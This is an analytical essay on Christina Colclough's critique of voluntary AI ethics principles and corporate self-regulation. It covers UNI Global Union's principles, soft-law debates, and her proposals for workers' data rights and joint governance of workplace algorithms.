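# Christina Colclough's critique of voluntary AI ethics principles and corporate self-regulation

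## The AI principles of 2017 to 2020 and the unions' own list

Christina Colclough is a labour-market researcher who advises trade unions and governments on digital technology at work. She is also a persistent critic of AI ethics principles, which are lists of values, such as fairness and transparency, that an organisation says AI should respect. Companies, ministries, universities and engineering societies published well over a hundred such lists between 2017 and 2020. Nearly all were voluntary, meaning an organisation could ignore its own list without breaking any law. Colclough holds that such lists do little unless public bodies enforce them and workers help govern the systems their employers use on them.

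Carnegie Council's profile *Christina J. Colclough* lists her as affiliated with FAOS, the employment relations research centre at Copenhagen University, and as a former director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade at UNI Global Union. UNI, based in Nyon, Switzerland, is a federation of service-sector unions that represents more than 20 million workers in over 150 countries. Her job there was to build its policy on the future of work at a time when, as she recalled in the Pondering AI podcast interview *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, most people still thought the topic was science fiction. She then left to found the Why Not Lab, a consultancy for unions, governments and progressive organisations. Those clients have a stake in her argument, which is a reason to check her factual claims against other people's work.

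### Soft law, self-regulation and ethics washing

Lawyers classify AI principles as soft law. Gary Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. These include codes of conduct, professional guidelines and private standards.

A voluntary principle gives a worker less recourse than a law does. Under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a worker can demand a copy of the personal data her employer holds on her, and if the employer refuses, she can go to a regulator with the power to fine it. If her employer has only published a principle of transparency, she can cite it, but the employer decides how to respond.

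Corporate self-regulation, in which a company sets its own rules for its AI and checks its own compliance, is only one part of soft law. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who generally defends soft law, emphasizes this point in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). His example is stem cell research, where the top journals enforce agreed standards without a statute by requiring scientists to show that they followed them before they can publish. He suggests that insurers, research funders and the authorities that act against deceptive business practices could play a similar role for AI. Those authorities would presumably catch a company that advertised a promise and then broke it. He still calls soft law second best, and defends it mostly because AI develops faster than legislatures act and spans the jurisdictions of too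 many agencies.

Ethics washing means professing ethical principles to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing conduct. The background essay to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a catalogue by a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, takes the term from the legal scholar Elettra Bietti and explains the reasoning behind the practice, which is that laws are unnecessary if companies regulate themselves well enough. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, also describes how in-house guidance is used to argue against binding rules. A list of principles can be voluntary, and even useless, without being ethics washing. Whether the charge is justified depends on what the organisation did after publishing the list, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

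### Counting the lists

The number of lists depends on what is counted. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched in five languages, excluded legislation and official standards, and found 84 documents, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and a federation of unions, UNI, one. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. Solidarity, which the researchers took to include social security, appeared in six. Documents that shared a principle also differed on how to put it into practice. For transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes.

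AlgorithmWatch's *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) counted more than 160 guidelines and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, gives the largest count, 634 soft-law programmes on AI up to the end of 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 to 2019. Governments had created more than a third of the programmes, and about 30 per cent of all the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

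Ten in 160 is about 6 per cent, far below 30 per cent. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Gutierrez and Marchant counted any public mention of a mechanism, including a committee, a set of indicators or an internal procedure. AlgorithmWatch required the issuer to have some means of sanctioning a breach. Even that test is fairly generous, since an in-house ethics board with the power to question the company's decisions could pass it, and AlgorithmWatch put the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica in its "binding" class. By either definition, most of the documents had no such mechanism.

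### Google, the Partnership on AI and the OECD

Google's list is the obvious example of one written by a company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven objectives in June 2018, among them that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be accountable to people. He also named some applications that Google would not pursue. Only Google could enforce these commitments, and the wording let it judge its own projects. In the text reprinted by Roger Clarke (2019) in *Principles for AI*, Google undertook to proceed where "we believe that the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks".

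Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Amazon started the Partnership on AI, which later admitted Amnesty International, the American Civil Liberties Union and other critics of the industry. Its members subscribed to tenets on privacy, safety and human rights. AlgorithmWatch classes both the tenets and Google's objectives as voluntary commitments, its term for undertakings that specify no consequence for a breach. The critics who joined therefore had no agreed penalty to invoke if a member broke the tenets.

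The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles as a Recommendation in 2019. All member governments signed, as did non-members such as Argentina and Brazil. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents and still classes the principles as soft law. The OECD cannot fine a government that neglects them, and citizens cannot sue to enforce them, but a government can turn them into domestic law, which is binding.

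UNI Global Union worked on this text through TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. The text includes a passage asking governments to ensure a fair transition for workers, partly through social dialogue, meaning talks with unions and employers. In a UNI statement at the time, general secretary Christy Hoffman said that big technology companies should not be left to regulate themselves. She welcomed the principles as "a much needed regulatory framework", although they had no regulator.

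### UNI's ten principles

UNI had by then published a list of its own. Clarke reprints the main English wording, and the fuller text, with its sub-points, is in the Spanish version, UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*. In short form, the ten are:

1. Demand transparent systems. People must be able to discover how and why a system made a decision. Workers can appeal a decision to a human, and they have a right to consultation on the development and deployment of systems.
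2. Fit an "ethical black box", a recorder that stores data on how a system works and on the ethical considerations built into it.
3. Make AI serve people and planet, with codes of ethics that protect dignity, privacy, diversity and human rights, and with care for ecosystems.
4. Keep humans in command. Machines remain tools in law. Workers can access, manage and control the data that AI systems generate, and can demand an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal.
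5. Ensure a genderless, unbiased AI, by identifying bias in a system and stopping it from spreading.
6. Share the benefits of AI broadly and equally.
7. Secure a just transition. Companies offer retraining and other jobs to the workers they displace, governments help too, and all workers keep the same fundamental rights whatever their form of employment.
8. Establish global and regional governance bodies on which unions sit beside designers, employers, researchers and others.
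9. Ban the attribution of responsibility to robots. A person answers for what a robot does.
10. Ban the AI arms race, including lethal autonomous weapons and cyber warfare.

Much of this was common to other AI principles of the time. The sixth principle opens with a sentence copied word for word from the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had drawn up at a conference in January 2017. It then adapts another, changing prosperity "shared broadly" to prosperity distributed "broadly and equally". The data clause in the fourth principle also follows Asilomar, but replaces "people" with "workers". UNI listed an article on Asilomar among its sources.

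Other parts of the list reflect specifically union concerns. Under the seventh principle, UNI suggested an algorithm called "8798" that would run inside an AI system and check it against the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. A system that failed would have to shut down. The name evidently refers to Conventions 87 and 98, on the right to organise and to bargain collectively. Nobody seems to have taken up the idea. In the podcast interview, Colclough imagined something similar, software that checks a company's compliance with its collective agreement, and said that no such system exists because there is no money in building one.

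### What set the unions' list apart

Google wrote its objectives for itself, while UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) was written for unions, workers and shop stewards, the employees whom colleagues elect to represent them to management. UNI called the contents "concrete demands". They gave one side of a negotiation a list of things to ask for, whereas a company that publishes principles makes a promise about itself.

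In the English introduction, reproduced in the OECD's catalogue entry *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, UNI told unions to write the points of action into collective agreements and global framework agreements. Collective agreements are negotiated contracts between a union and an employer, and are binding in many countries. Global framework agreements are the looser equivalent between a multinational company and a global union federation. UNI admitted that only a few company agreements worldwide yet contained such rights. It also wanted a global convention on ethical AI, which it called "the most viable guarantee for human survival".

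The unions' list was not itself enforceable. AlgorithmWatch classes it as a recommendation, because UNI was asking others to act. The governance bodies proposed in the eighth principle could only have recommended compliance procedures, which is also soft law. The list could become binding only through a contract or treaty that others had yet to sign.

The content of the unions' list does not stand out much. Clarke, an Australian consultant on technology and privacy, merged 30 sets of principles into a master list of 50 and scored 22 AI documents by how many of the 50 each at least modestly reflected. UNI's list scored 11, Google's scored 7, and the Partnership on AI's statement of its work scored 5, the same as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But Sony's company guidelines also scored 11, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines of April 2019 scored 37, far more than any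 other document. The score measures breadth, and a long document has more chances to touch each item. It does not measure whether anyone must comply. Clarke thought the documents impose no actual obligations, and the Commission's guidelines were as voluntary as the rest.

UNI published its list in late 2017, about half a year before Google's AI principles, but the exact date is unclear. UNI's web page shows 11.02.17, which a European reader will take for 11 February 2017. That date is too early for the current text, which refers to a companion document on workers' data that cites an opinion the EU's data protection authorities adopted only in June 2017. Read month-first, the date is 2 November 2017. Clarke gives December, and Jobin and colleagues give 17 December. The page may have gone up in November and the full document followed.

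The companion, UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection*, is the more practical of the two. Its central demand is that workers and their union representatives can access, influence, edit and delete the data that employers collect on them. It rules out consent as a legal basis for processing data at work. Workers who suspect that monitoring will infringe their privacy or dignity can call for a veto, which lasts until the employer has shown in writing that the monitoring will not do so and the workers have accepted this. Employers may not use location tracking for continuous monitoring. A data governance body would include shop stewards, who would receive training so that they can follow the discussion. The tenth principle is that unions should put the other nine into a collective agreement.

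Both documents credit UNI and name no individual. Colclough says in the podcast interview that in 2017 she wrote what became the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and on the ethics of AI. Only her word supports the claim of authorship, though her post at UNI makes it easy to believe. The claim that the AI list was the first is reasonably well supported, since the two German union papers in AlgorithmWatch's inventory, from the confederation DGB and the services union ver.di, both date from 2019. In UNI's statement on the OECD principles that same year, she said she was "proud to have been part of this work" and that unions must now use the text to hold governments to account. A year later she was arguing in public that principles of the kind she had written herself need enforcement.

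## Why Colclough held in 2020 that principles need enforcement

Colclough made this argument on 13 November 2020, in an online conversation with Wendell Wallach, who co-directed a project on AI and equality at Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The setting was friendly. Wallach had known her for years, and the OECD's profile *Christina Colclough* lists her on the project's advisory board. She opened with a talk about work in general, from insecure contracts to union busting, and most of what she said about principles came in answers to questions afterwards. Put in order, it has five steps:

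1. A word such as "fairness" does not specify who should find the outcome fair, and an employer and a worker may answer differently.
2. Unless governments create authorities that can check what companies do, principles are "almost worthless". A company will publish an annual report on its AI and consider the matter closed, as many do with reports on corporate social responsibility.
3. The boards on which technology companies review their own ethics include no workers, so they cannot say whether a system is fair to workers.
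4. Industry spends millions lobbying politicians not to act, which keeps binding rules away.
5. Public institutions therefore need a mandate to inspect companies, and workers need a seat at the table where people decide what a principle requires.

Colclough called principles "great", but said they were only words of good intent until somebody put them into practice. She described governments' adoption of them as "a big step". Her phrase "almost worthless" referred only to the OECD principles, and only if governments did nothing further to enforce them.

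### Fair for whom?

Suppose a warehouse uses software that gives the best shifts to the fastest pickers. The manager can call this fair because the same rule applies to everyone, while a picker who handles heavy goods can call it unfair because the software counts items and ignores their weight. A published commitment to fairness is compatible with both views.

*Politics by Automatic Means* (Cole, Cant and colleagues, 2022) examines IBM's guide to everyday AI ethics, which uses the example of a hotel that installs a virtual assistant in its rooms. On fairness, the guide covers only algorithmic bias. It doesn't mention low pay in the industry or the possibility that the assistant will deskill hotel staff or eliminate their jobs. Cole and colleagues conclude that employers and unions can both endorse fairness and mean different things by it, so a statement of principle mostly identifies what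 they will disagree about.

A vague principle can still be useful. Laws are full of words like "reasonable", and courts decide what they mean case by case. With a voluntary principle, the company decides this itself. Colclough's question also has more than two possible answers, because workers may disagree with each other. The fastest picker, for example, may like the software very much. Even when workers have a seat, a union has to arrive at a shared view of fairness by argument and votes.

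### Wallach's defence of soft law

Wallach remarked that Colclough spoke of soft law "almost pejoratively". He defended it as sometimes a good first step because legislatures are slow, the same reason Marchant gave. Marchant credits him with co-originating "process soft law", which includes oversight systems inside a company's board. But Wallach shared most of Colclough's worry and feared that companies were ethics washing. They differed mainly over what to do until the law catches up.

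Colclough agreed that building public institutions would take time, and said that perhaps people should "hurry up a little bit slowly". This does not really answer him, because if inspectors are five years away, employers will keep using software on their staff until then, under soft rules or none. A better reply would have been that a union can negotiate over a system without waiting for a legislature. She named the collective agreement as an accountability mechanism only later, when a listener asked for examples that work.

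### Are unenforced principles almost worthless?

Colclough claimed that companies will produce empty reports. As evidence, she said many company owners had told her they write their social responsibility reports only because they have to. She did not say how many owners, or where.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, cites firmer evidence. In one experiment, McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their professional association's code of ethics, and these participants made much the same decisions as a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies that develop AI. All of them thought ethics was important, but all said their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies is a tiny sample, and the experiment measured what individuals do after reading a code, which may differ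 from what a firm does after a public commitment. Still, both results are what one would expect if Colclough is right.

Soft law may also be less effective in the workplace than elsewhere. Gutierrez (2021) writes in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* that its most cited weakness is that it relies on aligned incentives, since an organisation must first believe that enforcement is in its own interest. Stem cell researchers follow their field's standards because they want to publish, but an employer that profits from a faster pace of work has no comparable reason to enforce a rule that slows it down.

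"Almost worthless" nevertheless looks too strong. Fairwork, a research project that scores digital platforms on how they treat workers, gave the delivery company Glovo low marks in Ecuador and Ghana. Glovo then consulted the project about a pledge to its couriers. According to Cole and colleagues, who work on a related project, the company guaranteed couriers a living wage for the hours they were logged in and set up an appeal process with access to a human representative, though it did not adopt all of Fairwork's suggestions. Glovo made these changes after bad publicity and scrutiny from an outside monitor, without a regulator forcing it to.

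Google's principles also gained some force when employees risked their careers to use them against one of its contracts, which Google presumably did not intend. Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Computer Weekly in *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments* that the principles did not stop Google from taking a contract with the Israeli government. But because Google had published them, employees who opposed the contract could organise around them. In the same article, the Oxford law professor Sandra Wachter admired those employees but thought the need for them showed that policy was failing.

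Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, defends principles as a basis for law. She concedes that government policy shifts clearly traceable to a particular set of principles are "few and far between", but most sets were then less than two years old, so it may have been too early to judge. Her main example is the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The group, which included trade unionists, invited public comment about half a year into the drafting. After publication, the Commission tested the guidelines' checklist in day-long interviews with 50 companies and in two surveys. It then based its proposed legal obligations for high-risk AI systems on the guidelines' seven key requirements. Stix wants other drafters to copy the process, starting with a survey of existing technology and law. She acknowledges complaints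 that industry had too much influence in the group.

Colclough could accept nearly all of this, since she too wanted governments to build on what they had adopted. The EU guidelines gained legal weight only when the Commission wrote them into proposed legislation, which illustrates her point about enforcement. Stix's example is more of a problem for Munn, who thinks writing principles is a dangerous distraction because it uses money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere.

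### Ethics boards and lobbying

Colclough said she had read about the internal boards of big technology companies and that there was "not one single worker on there", but she named no company. The claim is also odd because she had insisted in her opening talk that nearly everyone who earns a wage is a worker, including academics and professionals. That definition would also cover the junior legal compliance officer, who she thought could not truthfully say whom a system is fair to. She must have meant that the boards lack elected representatives. Unlike a compliance officer, who answers to management, a shop steward answers to colleagues who can vote for someone else.

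A board's powers may matter more than its composition. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles, then disbanded it about a week later, after members resigned. Munn notes that the council could not veto or halt anything. A shop steward on it would have had no more power than the other members.

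Colclough's evidence on lobbying was thin. She said that workers' data rights are weak across the world, that this is "no coincidence", and that California had partly exempted workers from its privacy act. She left her listeners to speculate about why California had done so. Others share her suspicion. Munn cites scholars who interpret corporate ethics programmes as a way of holding off regulation, as do Cole and colleagues. But slow legislatures would leave the same gap, as Wallach said, and nothing in the conversation shows whether lobbying or slow legislation was the cause.

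Colclough's conclusion that principles need enforcement does not depend on lobbying, because a principle that nobody enforces would still be unenforced if no company had ever lobbied. If lobbying is as effective as she feared, it is also a problem for her own remedy, because companies that can block a law can probably also get an inspectorate's mandate or budget cut.

### Inspectors and workers are separate remedies

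A regulator could enforce a principle of fairness without consulting workers, for instance by testing whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Hanna proposes enforcement of this kind, by an independent body with hands-on access to a company's model. Workers can bargain even where no AI regulator exists. When the clothing retailer H&M wanted to introduce radio tagging and algorithmic management in Germany, members of the union ver.di feared deskilling and more intense work. According to Cole and colleagues, the works council, which employees elect, secured a delay while the two sides negotiated over the risks.

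Colclough gave two examples of accountability, the collective agreement and the GDPR. Under the GDPR, she said, a worker or union can report a suspicion to the national data authority, and the authority must investigate.

There are practical reasons to want both regulation and collective bargaining. A regulator enforcing fairness must adopt someone's definition of it, and if no workers take part, it will probably adopt the employer's or a statistician's. Bargaining needs a union strong enough to insist, and usually some legal backing. H&M's works council could delay the technology because it had legal rights of co-determination, meaning a say in certain management decisions. The two remedies complement each other, but someone could accept Colclough's case for inspectors and reject her case for involving workers, or the reverse.

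Wallach doubted that the right people would be included. In his experience, the same few people speak for workers, women, indigenous communities and small nations, and some of them are just placeholders. Colclough answered that workplaces already have elected shop stewards. That is a good answer where there is a union, but few gig or informal workers have a shop steward. Earlier in her talk she had described gig workers with hardly any rights, and she later mentioned countries where up to 98 per cent of workers are in the informal economy. For representation outside the workplace, she suggested inviting a more diverse range of people to events and requiring companies to carry out broad impact assessments that involve the groups affected.

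He also asked whether union leaders understood the technology well enough. Colclough largely conceded that they did not, and blamed a general lack of public information. Employers apparently understood it no better. At talks before the pandemic, she used to ask them whether they had governance mechanisms for their algorithmic systems and knew how to unpack an algorithm, and "they all said no". She gave no numbers, and the audience at a talk is not a representative sample of employers. If the anecdote is roughly right, it supports her call for oversight but also weakens the case for relying on dialogue, since neither unions nor employers could explain the systems they were discussing.

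Colclough's solution was a lot of training, plus templates with questions for a review board to ask. Equipping unions with skills and tools is also her consultancy's business, according to *Christina Colclough*, a profile by the European think tank FEPS. But Wallach, not Colclough, raised the problem.

### What she adds to the academic critics

Academic criticism of AI principles was well under way by 2020. Munn later summarised it by calling the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Colclough made the first criticism when she asked "fair for whom?" and the third when she asked for inspectors. Munn's term "isolated" refers to engineers learning little about ethics at university and then joining an industry that ignores it. Colclough touched on this too when she said that her stepson was completing a computer science degree without any teaching on ethics or human rights.

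Munn recommends thinking more broadly, about injustice and power, and more narrowly, about accuracy and audits, backed by fines and lawsuits. He wants developers to work with groups they rarely consult, such as children, migrants and people of colour, but he gives unions no role. Such consultation leaves the decision with the company, while Colclough wants representatives whom the company did not choose.

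Cole and colleagues are much closer to Colclough's view. They point out that collective bargaining is already a way to turn principles into agreed detail, but that writers on AI ethics have rarely mentioned it. They searched the academic database Scopus and found 309 social science publications that matched both "AI ethics" and "work", of which only 58 discussed the ethics of AI in employment. They are more accepting of soft law than Colclough was. They think statutory rules offer the best accountability but still see a role for outside monitors like Fairwork, partly because few people get to shape legislation. Their agreement with Colclough is not entirely independent, because their project was supported by the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on whose Steering Committee she sat.

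### Her own seats

Colclough has spent years on bodies that produce soft law. She and an adviser from TUAC, the OECD's trade union committee, were the only union representatives among the 55 people the OECD lists as members of the expert group that helped scope its AI principles. The business delegates included IBM and Microsoft staff, and the invited experts included DeepMind and OpenAI staff. In August 2025 she joined the board of the Partnership on AI together with executives from Google DeepMind and IBM. She said then that employers were often introducing AI without the guardrails needed to protect workers' rights, and that she wanted to explore ways of governing it that benefit both management and workers.

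None of this contradicts what she said in 2020. She had not argued against writing principles, and one of her complaints was that workers were absent from the discussions. The Partnership thanked its departing directors for their "volunteer leadership", so the board seat is probably unpaid.

It is unclear whether such seats achieve much. The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) believing, much as Colclough did, that ethical principles are a first step and need binding safeguards. It left on 13 October 2020, a month before her conversation with Wallach, and wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Colclough told Wallach that people at the OECD, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on AI react to her with "Oh, it's her again", and that she was not sure what she said changed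 anything. TUAC's *Risk agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance* criticises later OECD guidance for not mentioning the risks AI poses to workers.

The seats she has held also differ from the ones she wants for workers. The Partnership appointed her to its board as the founder of a consultancy, whereas a shop steward has a mandate from colleagues and can invoke a contract if a collective agreement covers the system. Her experience on these bodies suggests that, as she argued, participation does little without some power to enforce. It also fits Wallach's complaint that the same few people repeatedly speak for everyone else.

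## Her alternative: data rights and joint control of workplace systems

Colclough had already published an alternative to corporate promises when she spoke with Wallach in November 2020. *Workers' rights* (2020), her September article in the online magazine Social Europe, urged unions to negotiate for rights over the data that employers gather about workers and for a permanent say in how employers run the software that uses it. She calls the second demand co-governance. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, supported the series that included the article. It also worked with her and Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, on a checklist for unions that came out in 2025.

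Both proposals cover algorithmic systems, meaning software that processes data about people to make or inform decisions, whether or not it uses machine learning. *Training Material* (Johnston and Colclough, 2023), written for the same federation's negotiators, includes even spreadsheet analysis, because its output can still be a judgement about somebody.

### The data lifecycle at work

Colclough follows workers' data through four stages and makes demands at each. Some of the demands restate rights that workers already have under the GDPR, but those rights would be new in most other places.

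At the collection stage, workers and stewards should know which tools an employer intends to use and where the data come from, and should be able to reject a tool. The GDPR covers part of this. Before introducing technology that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, an employer must carry out an impact assessment that documents the harm the system may do. Article 35 requires the employer to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate", although Colclough writes that employers must consult the workers. She adds that very few unions have access to these assessments or even know about them.

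The second stage is analysis, where software turns the data into inferences, which are predictions or profiles of a person, such as that she will probably resign within a year. Employers can use inferences to set schedules and pay, or to decide whom to hire and fire. Colclough wants workers to be able to see, correct, block or delete the inferences about them. She calls this a gap in regulation, although she notes that an inference counts as personal data if it can identify the person, so the GDPR already gives workers some access. The power to block matters more than access, because an employer could show a worker her risk score and still go on using it.

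Storage mainly raises the question of which jurisdiction's laws apply to the data. Colclough was worried about trade talks in and around the World Trade Organization on the "free flow of data", which she expected would let companies move data to wherever privacy protection was weakest. She therefore wanted workers to gain access to their data and control over it beforehand, in national law or collective agreements.

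Colclough uses the term "off-boarding" for an employer's deletion of data or transfer of data to someone else. She argues that unions should know what data the employer is passing on and to whom, and should be able to object to the transfer or even block it. At a minimum, they should be able to have data and inferences deleted once these have served their original purpose. She cites the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, though its rule on storage limitation fits this demand better.

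The GDPR gives most of these rights to individuals. Colclough suggests that a union coordinate its members' requests for their own data, which the regulation does not prevent, and hire lawyers and data analysts to interpret the replies. Two hundred files might show that part-time staff generally have low productivity scores, a pattern that one worker's low score would not reveal.

She also wants workers to pool such data for their own use. In *Towards Workers' Data Collectives* (2020), she imagines a body with an elected board that could compare hours worked with hours paid to find wage theft, but she concedes that the laws and institutions for it are not really in place.

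### Co-governance

Data rights let workers see what a system has recorded, but management still decides how to use the system. Colclough wants employers to be required to include stewards in that decision. Stewards would help assess a system before the employer introduces it and at intervals afterwards. Each time, the two sides would ask whether the system fulfils its purpose and complies with the law, whether it is biased, and how they could reduce any bias. They would negotiate the trade-offs and log both the predicted and actual outcomes.

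The log may be the most useful part. Suppose management introduces scheduling software and predicts that it will reduce overtime. If the prediction is in the log and overtime has risen a year later, the steward can compare the prediction with the result. Without a record, management can later claim that the software had a different purpose.

In the Pondering AI interview, Colclough distinguished this from participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help design it. Few workplaces can do that, because they buy most of their software. People whose judgement she trusts estimate that companies buy 90 to 96 per cent of their AI systems from outside, though she admitted that a firm figure is hard to give. Workers can still influence how the employer sets up the product and what it may use the product for.

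Buying software also creates what she calls "managerial fuzz". Senior managers decide that the company needs a hiring tool, the IT department chooses one, and human resources uses it. No one has clear responsibility for checking whether it suits the company or has begun to learn the wrong things. One chief executive told her that his managers had no time to learn how to govern such tools, because the company introduced a new one every four months on average. Johnston and Colclough describe the same problem for stewards, many of whom do not know whether to take a question to local human resources, head office or IT. Colclough proposes that the employer name the responsible department, explain how it assesses the tool, and tell workers when and how they can comment.

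The *Co-Governance Guide* of 2025 turns this into 27 questions for management. An earlier version had about 20 questions under seven themes, and the new one adds an eighth, on training. The themes, with some of the questions in paraphrase, are:

1. Transparency and contracts with suppliers. What systems does the employer use, for what purpose, and who designed and owns them?
2. Responsibility. Which managers are responsible for each system, and can they explain how it works?
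3. Harms and benefits. Did management assess the impact beforehand, and can workers see the assessment?
4. Data protection and rights. If data move to another jurisdiction, what happens to workers' rights?
5. Redress. How can a worker challenge a decision that management made with the help of an algorithm?
6. Adjustments. What does the supplier's contract provide if the system harms workers, and can workers see any compromise between efficiency and fairness?
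7. Training. What skills do managers and workers need to run and assess the systems?
8. Co-governance. How will workers take part continuously, and how will they share the gains, for instance through shorter hours or higher pay?

The guide warns stewards that a manager may be unable to answer, in which case the two sides should agree on a deadline.

Asking questions is still voluntary, and a manager who answers poorly breaks no rule, so the guide ends by showing how to rewrite a question as a contract clause. The question "Who designed and owns these systems?" becomes a clause requiring management to tell all workers, before it introduces a digital technology, about any developer or supplier with access to their personal data. Because the clause sets a deadline and makes management responsible for meeting it, a union can show that management broke it. The clause is narrower than the question,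 since it leaves out suppliers without access to personal data, and it requires management only to inform workers.

### Example: locating home care workers

In the interview, Colclough gave the example of a tool that shows managers where their home care workers are. These workers visit clients alone, so a manager who can find one quickly may be able to help her in an emergency. The same data would show how long she spent with each client and, if she takes the device home, where she goes in the evening. Colclough would let managers use the data for safety but not for evaluations, and would stop collection after working hours.

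An employer could instead publish a pledge to use location data fairly. The table compares the pledge with three clauses based on her conditions, assuming an EU workplace with a binding collective agreement.

| Commitment | How anyone would detect a breach | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge: "We use location data fairly" | There is no agreed test of what "fairly" means | The employer |
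| Clause: managers may look up a worker's location only for her safety | A log of who looked, when and why | The union, through a grievance and then an arbitrator or labour court |
| Clause: no use of location data in evaluation | Location data in an appraisal file, though a manager may simply remember what he saw | The union, by the same route; possibly also the data protection authority |
| Clause: no collection after working hours | Times recorded in the worker's own data | The union; the worker can also complain to the data protection authority |

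The last clause is the easiest to check, because a worker can request her location records under the GDPR and look for entries after the end of her shift. The ban on evaluation is much harder to check, so a union would also want regular access to the system's logs. In her essay on data collectives, Colclough similarly asks that stewards be able to see the datasets on behalf of a group of workers.

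Even all three clauses together might not cover some harmful systems. Johnston and Colclough describe an imaginary scheduling system for home care that is meant to increase the number of clients per worker and learns from past routes and client satisfaction. The system makes work more stressful. Workers from minority groups may do worse if clients' preferences are biased, and workers who do not match the preferences may get the worst hours and the sickest clients. The system does not evaluate anyone in the usual sense, so a manager could argue that the second clause permits it. A clause that listed the permitted uses and excluded all others would be safer than a ban on one use.

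### What the OECD found about consultation

The most frequently cited evidence for involving workers comes from *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), which draws on an OECD survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, and training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. According to Statista's summary of the results, respondents in finance were up to 18 percentage points more likely to report improvements where the employer had consulted workers or their representatives.

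This is a correlation, because nobody assigned firms to consult or not. An employer who asks workers about new software probably treats them better in other ways, and training was also associated with better outcomes. Employers may also be more willing to consult about a harmless tool than about one that will eliminate jobs. The survey recorded opinions about AI and covered only two sectors, neither of which employs home care workers.

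It is also unclear what respondents counted as consultation. British employers were the most likely to report consulting, followed by Irish and German ones, while French and American employers were less likely to do so. Yet French law requires all but small firms to consult elected representatives before introducing new technology, and British employers have weaker duties. Consultation is also less than Colclough asks for, since an employer can listen to everyone and then do as it planned. Even if consultation did cause the better outcomes, separate evidence would be needed to show that co-governance does too. The OECD planned to run the surveys again in 2026.

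### Drivers who won their data

Colclough's advice to coordinate data requests has had a harder test in two cases that Dubal (2025) examines in *Data Laws at Work*. In these cases, eleven drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to find out how software decided their pay, work and dismissals. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by former Uber driver James Farrar, brought the cases with the App Drivers and Couriers Union. They filed the requests to Ola in June 2020, before Colclough recommended coordinating such requests that September.

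In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers, rejecting both companies' defence that the information was a trade secret. It found that Ola's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" affected drivers significantly, and ordered the company to disclose its main assessment criteria and their role in automated decisions.

The victories changed little. Ola gave examples of the factors it used to allocate work, including a driver's cancellation history and the car's fuel type, but did not say how much each one counted. Its rules on pay and dismissal had also changed since the drivers filed their claims. By January 2025, Uber had not supplied adequate information and had instead paid the drivers a large penalty. Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, concludes that drivers could not use what they had learned to change how the companies paid or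 dismissed them.

She gives two reasons. Data laws treat workers like consumers who can refuse a service, but an employee who refuses her employer's software may have to leave her job. The laws also assume that workers who know the rules can follow or challenge them, but many systems have no fixed rules because they compare workers with each other and adjust continuously. According to leaked documents cited by Dubal, Amazon dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom 25 per cent. Publishing that rule would not protect anyone, because some workers will always be in the bottom quarter, however fast they all work.

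Dubal therefore wants legislators to ban automated systems from setting wages or dismissing people, just as minimum wage law prohibits low pay instead of merely requiring employers to disclose it. She still sees some value in workers' access to data. Individual drivers have used data requests to get their jobs back, and proof of how closely an app controls drivers helps them argue in court that they are employees.

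Dubal's study suggests that a union needs more than access to data, but Colclough also wants unions to be able to block inferences and negotiate a system's purpose. The repeated joint assessments she proposes at least respond to the problem of changing rules, and Dubal likewise wants employers to assess their systems periodically. But a committee that meets twice a year cannot keep up with software that changes weekly. The larger disagreement is over whether limits should come from statute or from bargaining. A statutory ban also covers workers whose union is too weak to win one, and a union cannot trade it away for higher pay.

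### How many workers can bargain?

Nearly 90 per cent of American workers, or about 130 million people, have no union to negotiate any of this, according to Axios's *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (July 2026). Unions represent about 36 per cent of education, training and library employees, but only 4.4 per cent of people in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, one of the two sectors in the OECD survey.

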